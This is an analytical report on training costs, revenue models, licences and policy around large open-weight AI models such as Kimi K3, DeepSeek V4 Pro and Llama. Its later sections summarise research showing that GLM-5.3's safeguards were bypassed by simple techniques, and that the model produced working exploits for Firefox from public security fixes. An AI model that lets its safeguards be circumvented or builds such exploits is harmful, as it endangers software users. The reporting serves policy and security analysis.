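### Grok-2

xAI launched Grok-2 as a closed model in August 2024 and published the weights a year later. The AI Index put its training cost at about $107 million, just inside nine figures. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $67 million at 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Across Denain and Wu's ranges the cost runs from $36 million to $166 million.

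The evidence for Grok-2's cost is weaker than for Llama's, because xAI has not published the GPU-hours and the operation count is an outside estimate. xAI also gave up less by releasing its model. Meta published its best model on the day it launched, whereas xAI had already launched Grok 3 and Grok 4 by the time it released Grok-2's weights.

### DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models

The Chinese open-weight models that followed are more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, yet those with published inputs cost much less to train. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek says on the model's download page that it trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the exact figure as 33 trillion.

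The next table gives estimated pre-training costs, assuming 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. The figures in brackets use Denain and Wu's extreme values for utilisation and price. For Llama, the estimates use the GPU-hours Meta reported, so only the price varies.

| Model | Weights published | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $62 million ($46–93 million) |
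| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | $7 million ($4–17 million) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | $13 million ($7–33 million) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $22 million ($12–55 million) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | unpublished | unknown | perhaps $22–99 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | as Kimi K3 | unpublished | unknown | Kimi K3's cost plus further training |

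The estimate for Kimi K2 can be compared with press reports that training K2 Thinking, a reasoning model built on K2, cost $4.6 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that sum would pay for K2's pre-training if the chips ran at about 36 per cent utilisation, close to what DeepSeek achieved with V3, so the figure is plausible for pre-training alone. But Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, reports that Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, called the figure unofficial and said the true cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up much of it.

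Kimi K2.5's cost depends on whether K2's training is included. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2's base model on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other data, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Training on these and K2's original 15.5 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5. K2.5 cost about $13 million if the base model's training is included, and about half that if it isn't. The full cost is the better measure of whether a release is a nine-figure model, because whoever downloads K2.5 benefits from all the training. A company's total spending, however, should include the shared base only once, as Denain and Wu do.

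DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated cost is far below $100 million. Its pre-training comes to $55 million even with the most expensive combination of inputs. DeepSeek has not given a cost for the later stages, in which it trained specialist models for different fields and then combined their skills in one model by distillation. In the central case, those stages would have had to cost $78 million, more than three times as much as pre-training, for the total to reach $100 million.

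### The missing number for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the hardest case to judge because its size alone makes a nine-figure cost possible. It has 104.2 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as V4 Pro. Moonshot has not disclosed the number or type of chips, the GPU-hours or the total training tokens, according to a Tencent Tech explainer of *Kimi K3*.

Without a token count, the best that anyone can do is to work backwards:

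4.45 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 71 trillion tokens

Pre-training alone would have cost Moonshot more than $100 million if it used over 28 trillion tokens at the highest estimated cost per token, or over 133 trillion at the lowest.

Known models offer a few ways to guess the real number.

| If Kimi K3 used | Tokens | Estimated cost | At the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| as much text as Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | $22 million | $12–54 million |
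| as much text as DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33 trillion | $46 million | $25–116 million |
| as many tokens per active parameter as Kimi K2 | 50 trillion | $71 million | $38–177 million |
| as many tokens per active parameter as DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 trillion | $99 million | $53–247 million |

The last row is almost exactly at the threshold, but it is probably too high, because 70 trillion tokens would be more than double what DeepSeek assembled for V4 Pro three months earlier. The first row is probably too low, because Moonshot had already trained K2.5 on 30 trillion tokens.

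Chip supply is a more useful constraint. Tencent Tech thinks Moonshot's resources resemble DeepSeek's, which it describes as thousands of H100-generation chips without large clusters of Nvidia's newest systems. At $2 per GPU-hour, a final run that costs $100 million takes 50 million GPU-hours. That would take almost 14 months on 5,000 such chips, longer than the year between K2 and K3. It would take seven months on 10,000, which is possible but would leave few chips for anything else. A six-month run on 5,000 chips would process about 31 trillion tokens and cost $43 million.

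Tencent Tech is guessing about the chips, but Moonshot did have to pause new subscriptions after the launch because it ran short of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. That is consistent with the company having few chips to spare. Lambert, who visited Moonshot, writes in an article on *Kimi K3* that Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, though they can put a larger share of it into training because demand for AI services took off later in China.

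Moonshot's reported 2.5-fold efficiency gain over K2 doesn't lower any of these costs, because the price per operation and the number of operations needed for 33 trillion tokens stay the same.

If K3 cost nine figures, post-training is the most likely reason. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine teacher models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them all into the final model. If pre-training used 33 trillion tokens and cost $46 million, a $100 million total would leave $54 million for post-training. This money would buy about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations at 10 per cent utilisation, just under half the number used in pre-training. That would be a lot of reinforcement learning for an open model, but Moonshot's 51.2 million sandboxes suggest a large effort.

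K3's final training run probably cost between $40 million and $90 million, with perhaps a one in four chance that it cost more than $100 million. These estimates rely on judgement, most of which could be replaced by calculation if Moonshot published the token count.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and other recent releases

Kimi K3.1 Pro is more likely than K3 to have cost nine figures, because its cost includes everything that Moonshot spent on K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a post-trained version of the same model. Its gains suggest that the extra spending went mainly on reinforcement learning for long tasks. Artificial Analysis found that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line test, rose from 13 to 67 per cent, while its score on a set of hard physics problems rose only from 23 to 25 per cent.

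Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, which limits how much the additional training could have cost. If that training began after K3's launch and ran on 5,000 chips without a break, it used about 12 million GPU-hours, or $24 million. Adding the $46 million for K3's pre-training brings the total to $70 million, before counting K3's post-training. K3.1 Pro is the most likely of the Chinese releases to have cost at least $100 million, and it would need only another $30 million to reach that.

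Z.ai's models are smaller. GLM-5, from February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. The product of those two numbers, in billions and trillions, is 1,140, and the pre-training would have cost about $15 million. If the later GLM-5.3 builds on the same base, as its name suggests, Z.ai would have had to spend more than five times that on further training for the total to reach $100 million.

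It is less clear whether Amazon's Ergo passes the test. Amazon published the weights only on 1 December 2026, and it can afford a far larger training run than Moonshot or Z.ai. A model with 150 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would barely pass, and neither number is extreme for a company of Amazon's size. Ergo's scores are a poor guide to its cost, since models as similar in ability as Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 can differ enormously in training compute.

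None of these releases is open source in the strict sense. Llama and Grok-2 came without their training data and under licences that restrict what users may do. SemiAnalysis's data page on *Kimi K3* lists its licence as Moonshot's own, not a standard open-source one. Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, has 70 billion parameters, and training it on about 15 trillion tokens would have cost about $14 million. A strictly open-source model would need a budget roughly seven times as large to reach nine figures.

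### Behemoth and Grok 3

Two further models would have made the answer clearer if their developers had published them on schedule.

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training. The model had 288 billion active parameters out of nearly two trillion, and Meta described a training set of more than 30 trillion tokens. Multiplying active parameters in billions by tokens in trillions gives 8,640, which is above the threshold. Under the standard assumptions, the run would have cost about $117 million.

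Like Llama 3.1 405B, Behemoth is a borderline case, because whether it cost $100 million depends on the price of a GPU-hour. Meta reported that each of the 32,000 GPUs training it was performing 390 trillion operations a second, or 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak. At that speed, training on 30 trillion tokens takes about 37 million GPU-hours. That comes to $74 million at $2 per GPU-hour and reaches $100 million at $2.71.

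Meta did not release Behemoth's weights, but it did release smaller models trained with Behemoth as their teacher. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, took about 2.4 million GPU-hours, or $5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This final-run cost excludes the cost of training Behemoth. Including it would raise Maverick's total to $80 million, although Meta used Behemoth to train more than one model, so its cost should be divided among them.

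Grok 3 would be a much clearer case. Epoch AI estimates that its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which implies a cost of at least $225 million under the standard assumptions, or $120 million with the cheapest combination in Denain and Wu's ranges. When xAI published Grok-2 in August 2025, Elon Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, around February 2026. Grok 3 can't count as an open release without confirmation that xAI released the weights. If they are released, it will be a nine-figure open model at any reasonable rental price, unless Epoch AI's compute estimate is badly wrong.

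### Counting the whole programme

Whether several models count as nine-figure releases depends on whether the cost includes the rest of the developer's research computing. Denain and Wu could measure the share of research computing that goes to final training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai because both companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

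| Company and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Total spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The whole programme reaches nine figures if this multiple is at least $100 million divided by the cost of the final run. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose final run cost $62 million, that threshold is 1.6. This is far below every multiple in the table, and below the 2.25 that Cottier and colleagues' hardware costs imply for GPT-4. Meta would have had to run very few experiments to keep the programme under $100 million.

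If Kimi K3's pre-training cost $46 million, its total cost would have to be 2.2 times that to reach nine figures. That multiple is just under GPT-4's and half of MiniMax's, so K3 very likely cost nine figures unless it used much less text than DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro would need a multiple of 4.6, slightly above MiniMax's and well below Z.ai's, so it could fall on either side of the threshold. Kimi K2 would need a multiple of 15, higher than any of the three companies' multiples, so it probably wasn't a nine-figure model by any count.

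These multiples cover only computing, so the true cost of a programme, including salaries, is higher. Z.ai's $216 million also excludes research done on hardware it owns or leases, because its prospectus reports only what it paid outside suppliers of computing.

A bigger problem is that the multiples describe whole companies rather than single models. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than $100 million on research computing in a year and release many of their models openly, but this doesn't show that either has released a nine-figure model, because a year's spending covers several models. MiniMax's $141 million also covered its Hailuo video models. To have cost $100 million, a single model would have had to use 71 per cent of the year's research computing at MiniMax, or 46 per cent at Z.ai.

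The spending also doesn't correspond exactly to the year's releases. Some of it goes on models that the company never releases, and some on experiments that help only the next generation. Denain and Wu partly account for this by matching each period's spending to models that came out a quarter later, but this still leaves out the early spending on a method that takes two years to develop. Moonshot, for example, built K3 partly on what it learned from K2. An accountant could charge those earlier experiments to K2, to K3 or to both, and each choice gives K3 a different cost.

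Multiplying the cost of a model's final run by its company's multiple means assuming that every dollar of final training needed the same amount of research. A first model with a new design probably needed more than its share, and an update such as Kimi K3.1 Pro probably needed less. The assumption hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, since experiments costing less than two-thirds as much as the final run would have brought its total to nine figures. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, whether the total reaches nine figures depends on the assumption.

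## Who pays for an open release and why

A developer that publishes its model's weights can still sell access to the model, but other companies can run the same weights and sell access too. Those companies don't have to recover the cost of training, so they can charge less. This makes a nine-figure training bill harder to earn back from an open model than from a closed one, and most developers that publish weights also count on some other return.

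### The break-even sum

Developers sell access mainly through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get an answer back. A developer's margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers. If nobody else serves the model, the developer breaks even once its revenue reaches the cost of the final training run divided by that margin. To recover the cost of a $100 million run, the developer needs $143 million of revenue at a 70 per cent margin, $200 million at 50 per cent and $400 million at 25 per cent.

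Now suppose that the developer handles only a share s of the paid use and collects a royalty q, a fraction of revenue, from the hosts that handle the rest. Before the developer breaks even, customers of all the hosts together have to spend

F ÷ (s × m + (1 − s) × q)

The table applies this to a $100 million run with a 50 per cent margin.

| Share of use the developer serves | Total spending needed, no royalty | With a 20% royalty |
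|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $286 million |
| 25% | $800 million | $364 million |
| 10% | $2,000 million | $435 million |

A developer that loses most of the hosting business needs a very popular model to break even, although a royalty removes most of that problem.

The table assumes that prices stay the same, but competition between hosts can lower them. If a million tokens sell for $6 and cost $3 to serve, the developer keeps $3. If rivals push the price down to $4, it keeps $1 and has to sell three times as many tokens to earn the same amount. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), anyone could host R1, so the cost of renting chips capped what DeepSeek could charge.

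### Kimi K3 as a test case

DeepSeek launched R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 much closer to its closed rivals, at $3 and $15, against $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also uses a lot of tokens, so running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with it cost only 29 per cent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol ($2,437 against $3,443, according to Taboga).

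If customers send three input tokens for every output token, K3 brings in an average of $6 per million tokens. At a 50 per cent margin, Moonshot would have to sell about 33 trillion tokens to recover $100 million. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, carried 58 trillion tokens in one week of July 2026. At $0.23 per million, the average price of open models on OpenRouter in mid-2025, Moonshot would have to sell 870 trillion tokens for the same revenue. Coding agents would lower K3's average price somewhat, because they resend the same text many times and model developers discount input they have already processed.

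The 50 per cent margin is an assumption, but the price of Moonshot's next model suggests a minimum. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, costs $2 and $10, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). If that price covers the cost of serving the model, and K3 cost no more to serve, Moonshot's margin on K3 was at least a third.

Moonshot's revenue suggests that K3 could pay for a nine-figure final run, though only just. Taboga reports annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026, the month before K3's release. By August it had reached $1 billion, according to DoNews' *月之暗面Kimi K3驱动年收冲刺20亿美元* (2026), a machine-written news brief whose growth figure is consistent with Taboga's June figure. That increase is about $58 million a month. If all of it came from K3 and half was margin, K3 would earn back $100 million in about three and a half months, slightly longer than the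 99 days between its launch and that of K3.1 Pro.

The rest of the programme would take far longer to pay off. If the ratio of research computing to final runs were like MiniMax's or Z.ai's, a $100 million final run would go with $440 million to $810 million of research computing in total. Earning that back at the same rate would take 15 to 28 months, and K3 would be long out of date by then.

### What K3's licence requires

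The licence for Kimi K2 unusually required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, as Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot AI kept that condition for K3 and added a stricter one for hosting businesses, which give customers meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. A hosting business that, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

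The $20 million includes revenue from the whole company, not just AI, so a large cloud provider needs an agreement even if it has earned nothing from K3. Running K3 internally doesn't require an agreement, nor does using it through Moonshot or a certified partner. A company doesn't count as a hosting business just because it builds the model into a specific feature of its own product or passes requests to another host.

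*Kimi's tightrope*, an article on the technology-policy blog Interconnected, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, and predicts that Moonshot will get a share of these platforms' revenue. That seems right, since DoNews lists revenue sharing with cloud companies among the main ways Moonshot hopes to double its annual revenue to $2 billion by the end of 2026. Signing a contract also exposes American platforms to legal restrictions that might not apply if they only downloaded the model.

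On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. Royalties would explain why none charged less, but new hosts may instead copy the developer's price at first. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists five hosts for a new Meta model, and they also charged identical prices the day after its release.

### Whether K3 still counts as open

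K3 is open weight but not open source in the strict sense. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently uses the term "open weight" in its own materials.

How open K3 is in practice depends on the user. A hospital with enough chips can run it on its own patients' records without paying Moonshot or telling the company anything. A large cloud company has much less freedom than it had with K2. A customer who can't afford the hardware has to rent access from a host, and the price may now include a payment to the developer, as it does with a closed model. That customer can still choose between hosts, and researchers can still study and modify the weights.

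Licences will probably tighten as costs rise, at least among developers that earn their money by selling tokens. In the break-even table, when the developer serves a quarter of the use, a royalty more than halves the spending needed to break even, and the saving in dollars grows in proportion to the training bill. Meta's two open releases of 2026 fit this pattern. It gave Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, a "permissive" licence, but attached commercial terms to a much larger model. Competition works against tightening, because a host that dislikes the terms can offer another developer's model instead.

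### Start-ups that need attention and capital

Moonshot began with a closed model. According to Interconnected, the first Kimi was received so poorly that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Programmers abroad then found those models cheap and useful, and by July 2026 K3 was on the front page of the New York Times. Other companies hosting the models took revenue that might have gone to Moonshot, but they also reached customers it had no chips to serve. The publicity evidently helped sales to businesses too. *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (DIGITIMES, 2026) puts API sales to companies at 70 per cent of Moonshot's revenue.

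Investors can pay for a $100 million training run long before customers do. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at about $30 billion in July, and by September it was raising money at $50 billion. At that valuation, selling 1 per cent of the company brings in $500 million, enough for five such runs. Investors eventually want profits, so the company still has to break even, but it has more time to do so.

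DeepSeek depends less on outside investors because it grew out of a hedge fund, but it too has looked for more revenue. On 16 August 2026 it raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla identifies as the first increase in an open model's list price. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, added another way to earn money from downloadable weights in 2025 when it launched Tinker, a paid service for adapting open-weight models to a customer's own data.

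Few start-ups can count on enough attention to make this work. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that only the most successful open models get any adoption, and expects many small and mid-sized developers to move to a niche or change their business plan.

### Meta's change of policy

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the business case in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta's main business wasn't selling access to models, so publishing one cost it little revenue. Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed model, and expected outside developers to improve the software around Llama. A good free model also helps a company like Meta by limiting what rivals can charge for theirs. Taboga finds the same logic in the history of software, where a company that controls distribution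 or the customer relationship gains when adjacent products get cheaper.

Meta then kept the weights of its first Muse models private. It returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 and said more would follow soon, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Zuckerberg's stated reasons were now mostly political. In an essay published the same day, he warned against a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). He also called for lower barriers to open models so that the United States could compete with China.

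The larger release came in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. The title implies that Meta has not published the weights of Muse Wonder, a stronger model it introduced the same month. Meta's current policy is therefore to publish capable models but keep its best one closed.

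The 2024 argument is also somewhat weaker now that Meta sells access to models. Tunguz's *The ads model reimagines AI APIs* describes two price tiers. Customers who want privacy pay $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.3. Customers who let Meta train on their data get a discount, and Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists $0.10 and $0.20 for the preceding version. With three input tokens to one output token, the averages are $2.00 and about $0.13, so Meta gives up nearly $1.90 per million tokens to get the data. It can't collect that data when another company hosts the model, but the discount is large enough to draw customers away from other hosts, who charge the full price for Muse Spark Open.

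### Cloud and chip companies

Amazon sells access to Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) lists the price as $1 and $3 per million tokens. Amazon (2026) says it released the weights because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had also asked for an open model from an American company.

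Ergo also helps Amazon sell chips. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that the standard version on Bedrock produces more than 400 tokens a second, while a "Turbo" mode reaches 2,200 on Amazon's new Trainium3SR chip. Downloading the weights doesn't give a rival host access to that chip. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as unsure how easy Ergo will be to run elsewhere at first, because Amazon optimised it for its own hardware.

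Nvidia has a simpler reason to publish models. It sells chips, and nearly everyone who runs a model needs them. Its Nemotron models are for companies that build specialised agents, and for some of these models it has released the training data and recipes as well as the weights. Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, or about $100 million every three hours. If its margin on extra sales were 70 per cent, a $100 million training run would pay for itself by raising a year's revenue by about 0.04 per cent. An effect that small would be impossible to detect in the accounts, so nobody can show that Nvidia's open models pay for themselves, but the company can easily afford them even if they don't.

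A company that can afford a nine-figure run may not choose one for an open model. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, according to Faisal, so at the prices used earlier, Amazon would have needed about 135 trillion training tokens for pre-training to cost $100 million. Muse Spark Open would have needed about 177 trillion. Both figures are several times what any open developer has reported, so neither final run is likely to have cost nine figures.

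### Smaller models and last year's models

Some closed developers publish the weights of models that compete little with what they sell. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, after DeepSeek's success led Altman to say that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. The Information described the release as a way to win goodwill from developers and the US government by offering an alternative to Chinese models. OpenAI designed the models to run on modest hardware, so they cost a small fraction of what a frontier model does.

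xAI had already sold Grok-2 exclusively for a year when it published the weights, and few customers would still pay for the older model. The release therefore cost xAI almost nothing, whatever the training had cost. This makes delayed release the cheapest way for a closed developer to publish a nine-figure model, but everyone else gets the weights when they are least valuable. Moonshot sold K3 exclusively for only 11 days and K3.1 Pro for 12, too little time to recover a meaningful share of the cost.

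### Governments

A government can pay for an open model without expecting revenue from it. SK Telecom built A.X K2 as part of South Korea's "Sovereign AI foundation model" project, with a grant from the science ministry. The purpose, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report*, is to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary systems and spread AI through Korean industry, government and universities. The Korean company Upstage argues in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that the country needs its own openly available model that is strong in Korean. An open release suits these aims because local companies can adapt the model and keep using it if the original developer fails.

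The budgets are still small. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25 per cent utilisation, training SK Telecom's A.X K2 would have cost about $4 million. Upstage's model has only 15 billion active parameters, and pre-training it on about 12 trillion tokens would have cost about $2.4 million on the same assumptions. A $100 million run would cost about 26 times as much as A.X K2's. Many governments could afford that, but South Korea's programme has so far built competence in training large models without bringing the country near the frontier.

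### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

If open models threaten the companies that sell models or chips, those companies' share prices should fall when open models are released. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share price changes around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
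| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |

The American market fell by the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips. Moonshot made no such claim for K3 and charged near-frontier prices. This time the heaviest losses fell on Chinese companies that also sold near-frontier models and little else. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open models, but their other businesses profit from those models, and their shares moved little. Taboga concludes that open weights shift profits within the industry rather than eliminate them.

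The data don't support much more than that. Both periods overlapped with an earnings season, and the July one also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga presents the figures as descriptive and doesn't try to isolate the effect of either model. The July period ended ten days before Moonshot published K3's weights, so investors were reacting to a strong new competitor and a promise to release its weights. Zhipu had the best open model until then, and its shares might have fallen as far if K3 had been closed.

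Still, the pattern matters for who can fund the next large open training run. A start-up that pays for training by selling shares can lose a third of its value in two days when a rival publishes something better. Meta's share price is also suggestive, although there are only two data points. It rose in January 2025, when Meta gave its models away, and fell in July 2026, when Meta had begun to sell them.

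### Whether rising costs will end open releases

Rising training costs are the main reason to think developers will stop releasing their best models openly. Costs at the frontier are growing about 3.5-fold a year, and every figure in the break-even table grows with them. At a 50 per cent margin, a developer that serves every customer itself needs $2 billion of revenue to recover the cost of a $1 billion training run. If it serves only a quarter of the market and collects no royalty, customers must spend $8 billion in total on the model. Moonshot hopes to reach $2 billion a year from all its products, while Anthropic, whose annual revenue is above $65 billion by SemiAnalysis's estimate, would take in that much in about 11 days. Some developers have already begun to hold back. Meta keeps its best model closed, and Interconnected notes that Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model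 only through its own cloud.

Nathan Lambert replies that investment will keep open models coming for longer than people expect. Some of it will come from governments. He thinks every wealthy country will come to see AI as a matter of influence and national security, and that open models are likely to be the only way for most of them to get started. Events in 2026 have so far supported his prediction about investment. Amazon published its first open-weight model, Meta came back, and Moonshot's valuation rose by $20 billion in about two months, even as the largest closed training runs became more expensive.

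The arithmetic is persuasive for billion-dollar runs but much less so for $100 million ones. No open developer that depends on selling tokens could recover $1 billion today, and the companies rich enough to absorb the loss have chosen to publish much smaller models. But Moonshot could plausibly earn back $100 million within months on K3's terms, and for Amazon, Meta or Nvidia that is a minor expense. Lambert's forecast, that the best open models will most likely keep trailing closed ones by six to nine months, could come true without anyone giving away a billion-dollar model.

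## Whether law or safety concerns would stop a release

A developer that can afford to give away a $100 million model may still withhold it if a law forbids publishing the weights or if the developer fears how people would use them. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set compute thresholds for advanced models, but neither forbids publishing weights. Bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would let the government block some releases.

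### Why a release is irreversible

A company that sells access to a model can switch it off after release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The same order would have done little to stop people using an open-weight model, because thousands of them would already have had copies.

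*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get round an open model's built-in safeguards with clever prompts or by training the model further. Clever prompts sometimes work on closed models too, but the developer of a closed model can close the user's account and fix the weakness for everyone.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and their test mostly shows how much effort each company put into its safeguards. Z.ai could train its next model to refuse more firmly, but anyone with the weights could train it to stop refusing.

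### The Firefox experiment

Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could use that gap to attack the Firefox browser (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). They imitated an unskilled attacker with limited resources, gave the model only information that was public when each version came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 of computing each.

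The whole Firefox project, including preparation and early trials, cost over $100,000, so an attacker starting from nothing would have spent far more than $1,000. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. Ament and colleagues worked in an offline environment and make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of open weights either. The researchers paid for access through an API, as they would have for a closed model, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. A closed model with equally weak safeguards would presumably have given the same result. Open weights still matter because an attacker could get around stricter hosts by renting chips and running a private copy.

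### The case for releasing weights

Defenders can use the same abilities. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced the model. In Z.ai's results, GLM-5.3 is closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests finding known vulnerabilities, against 83.8 for Mythos 5, but 54.4 against 78.0 on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. For example, a volunteer who maintains a small software library can run an open model without asking a company for special access.

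But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them to users. The Firefox experiment helped a little, because the researchers reported a previously unknown flaw and Mozilla repaired it on 27 October.

Open weights also let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission. CAISI, for instance, could test DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware it controlled. A broader argument for open weights is that they reduce the concentration of power. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build a frontier model, as an article in Just Security points out, and many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. A large open model would shift less power than this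 suggests, because running it still takes a data centre, but its users could choose who runs it.

The strongest compromise is to delay the open release. Open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by months, and the UK's AISI treats that gap as time for people with access to closed systems to prepare. Anthropic used the time this way in Project Glasswing, giving selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

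Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had at first given access only to selected security partners. By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues were describing the model as released without meaningful safeguards. Safety concerns therefore delayed this release by about six weeks at most but did not stop it.

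### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, including post-training and the computing used to make synthetic data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to impose fines from August 2026.

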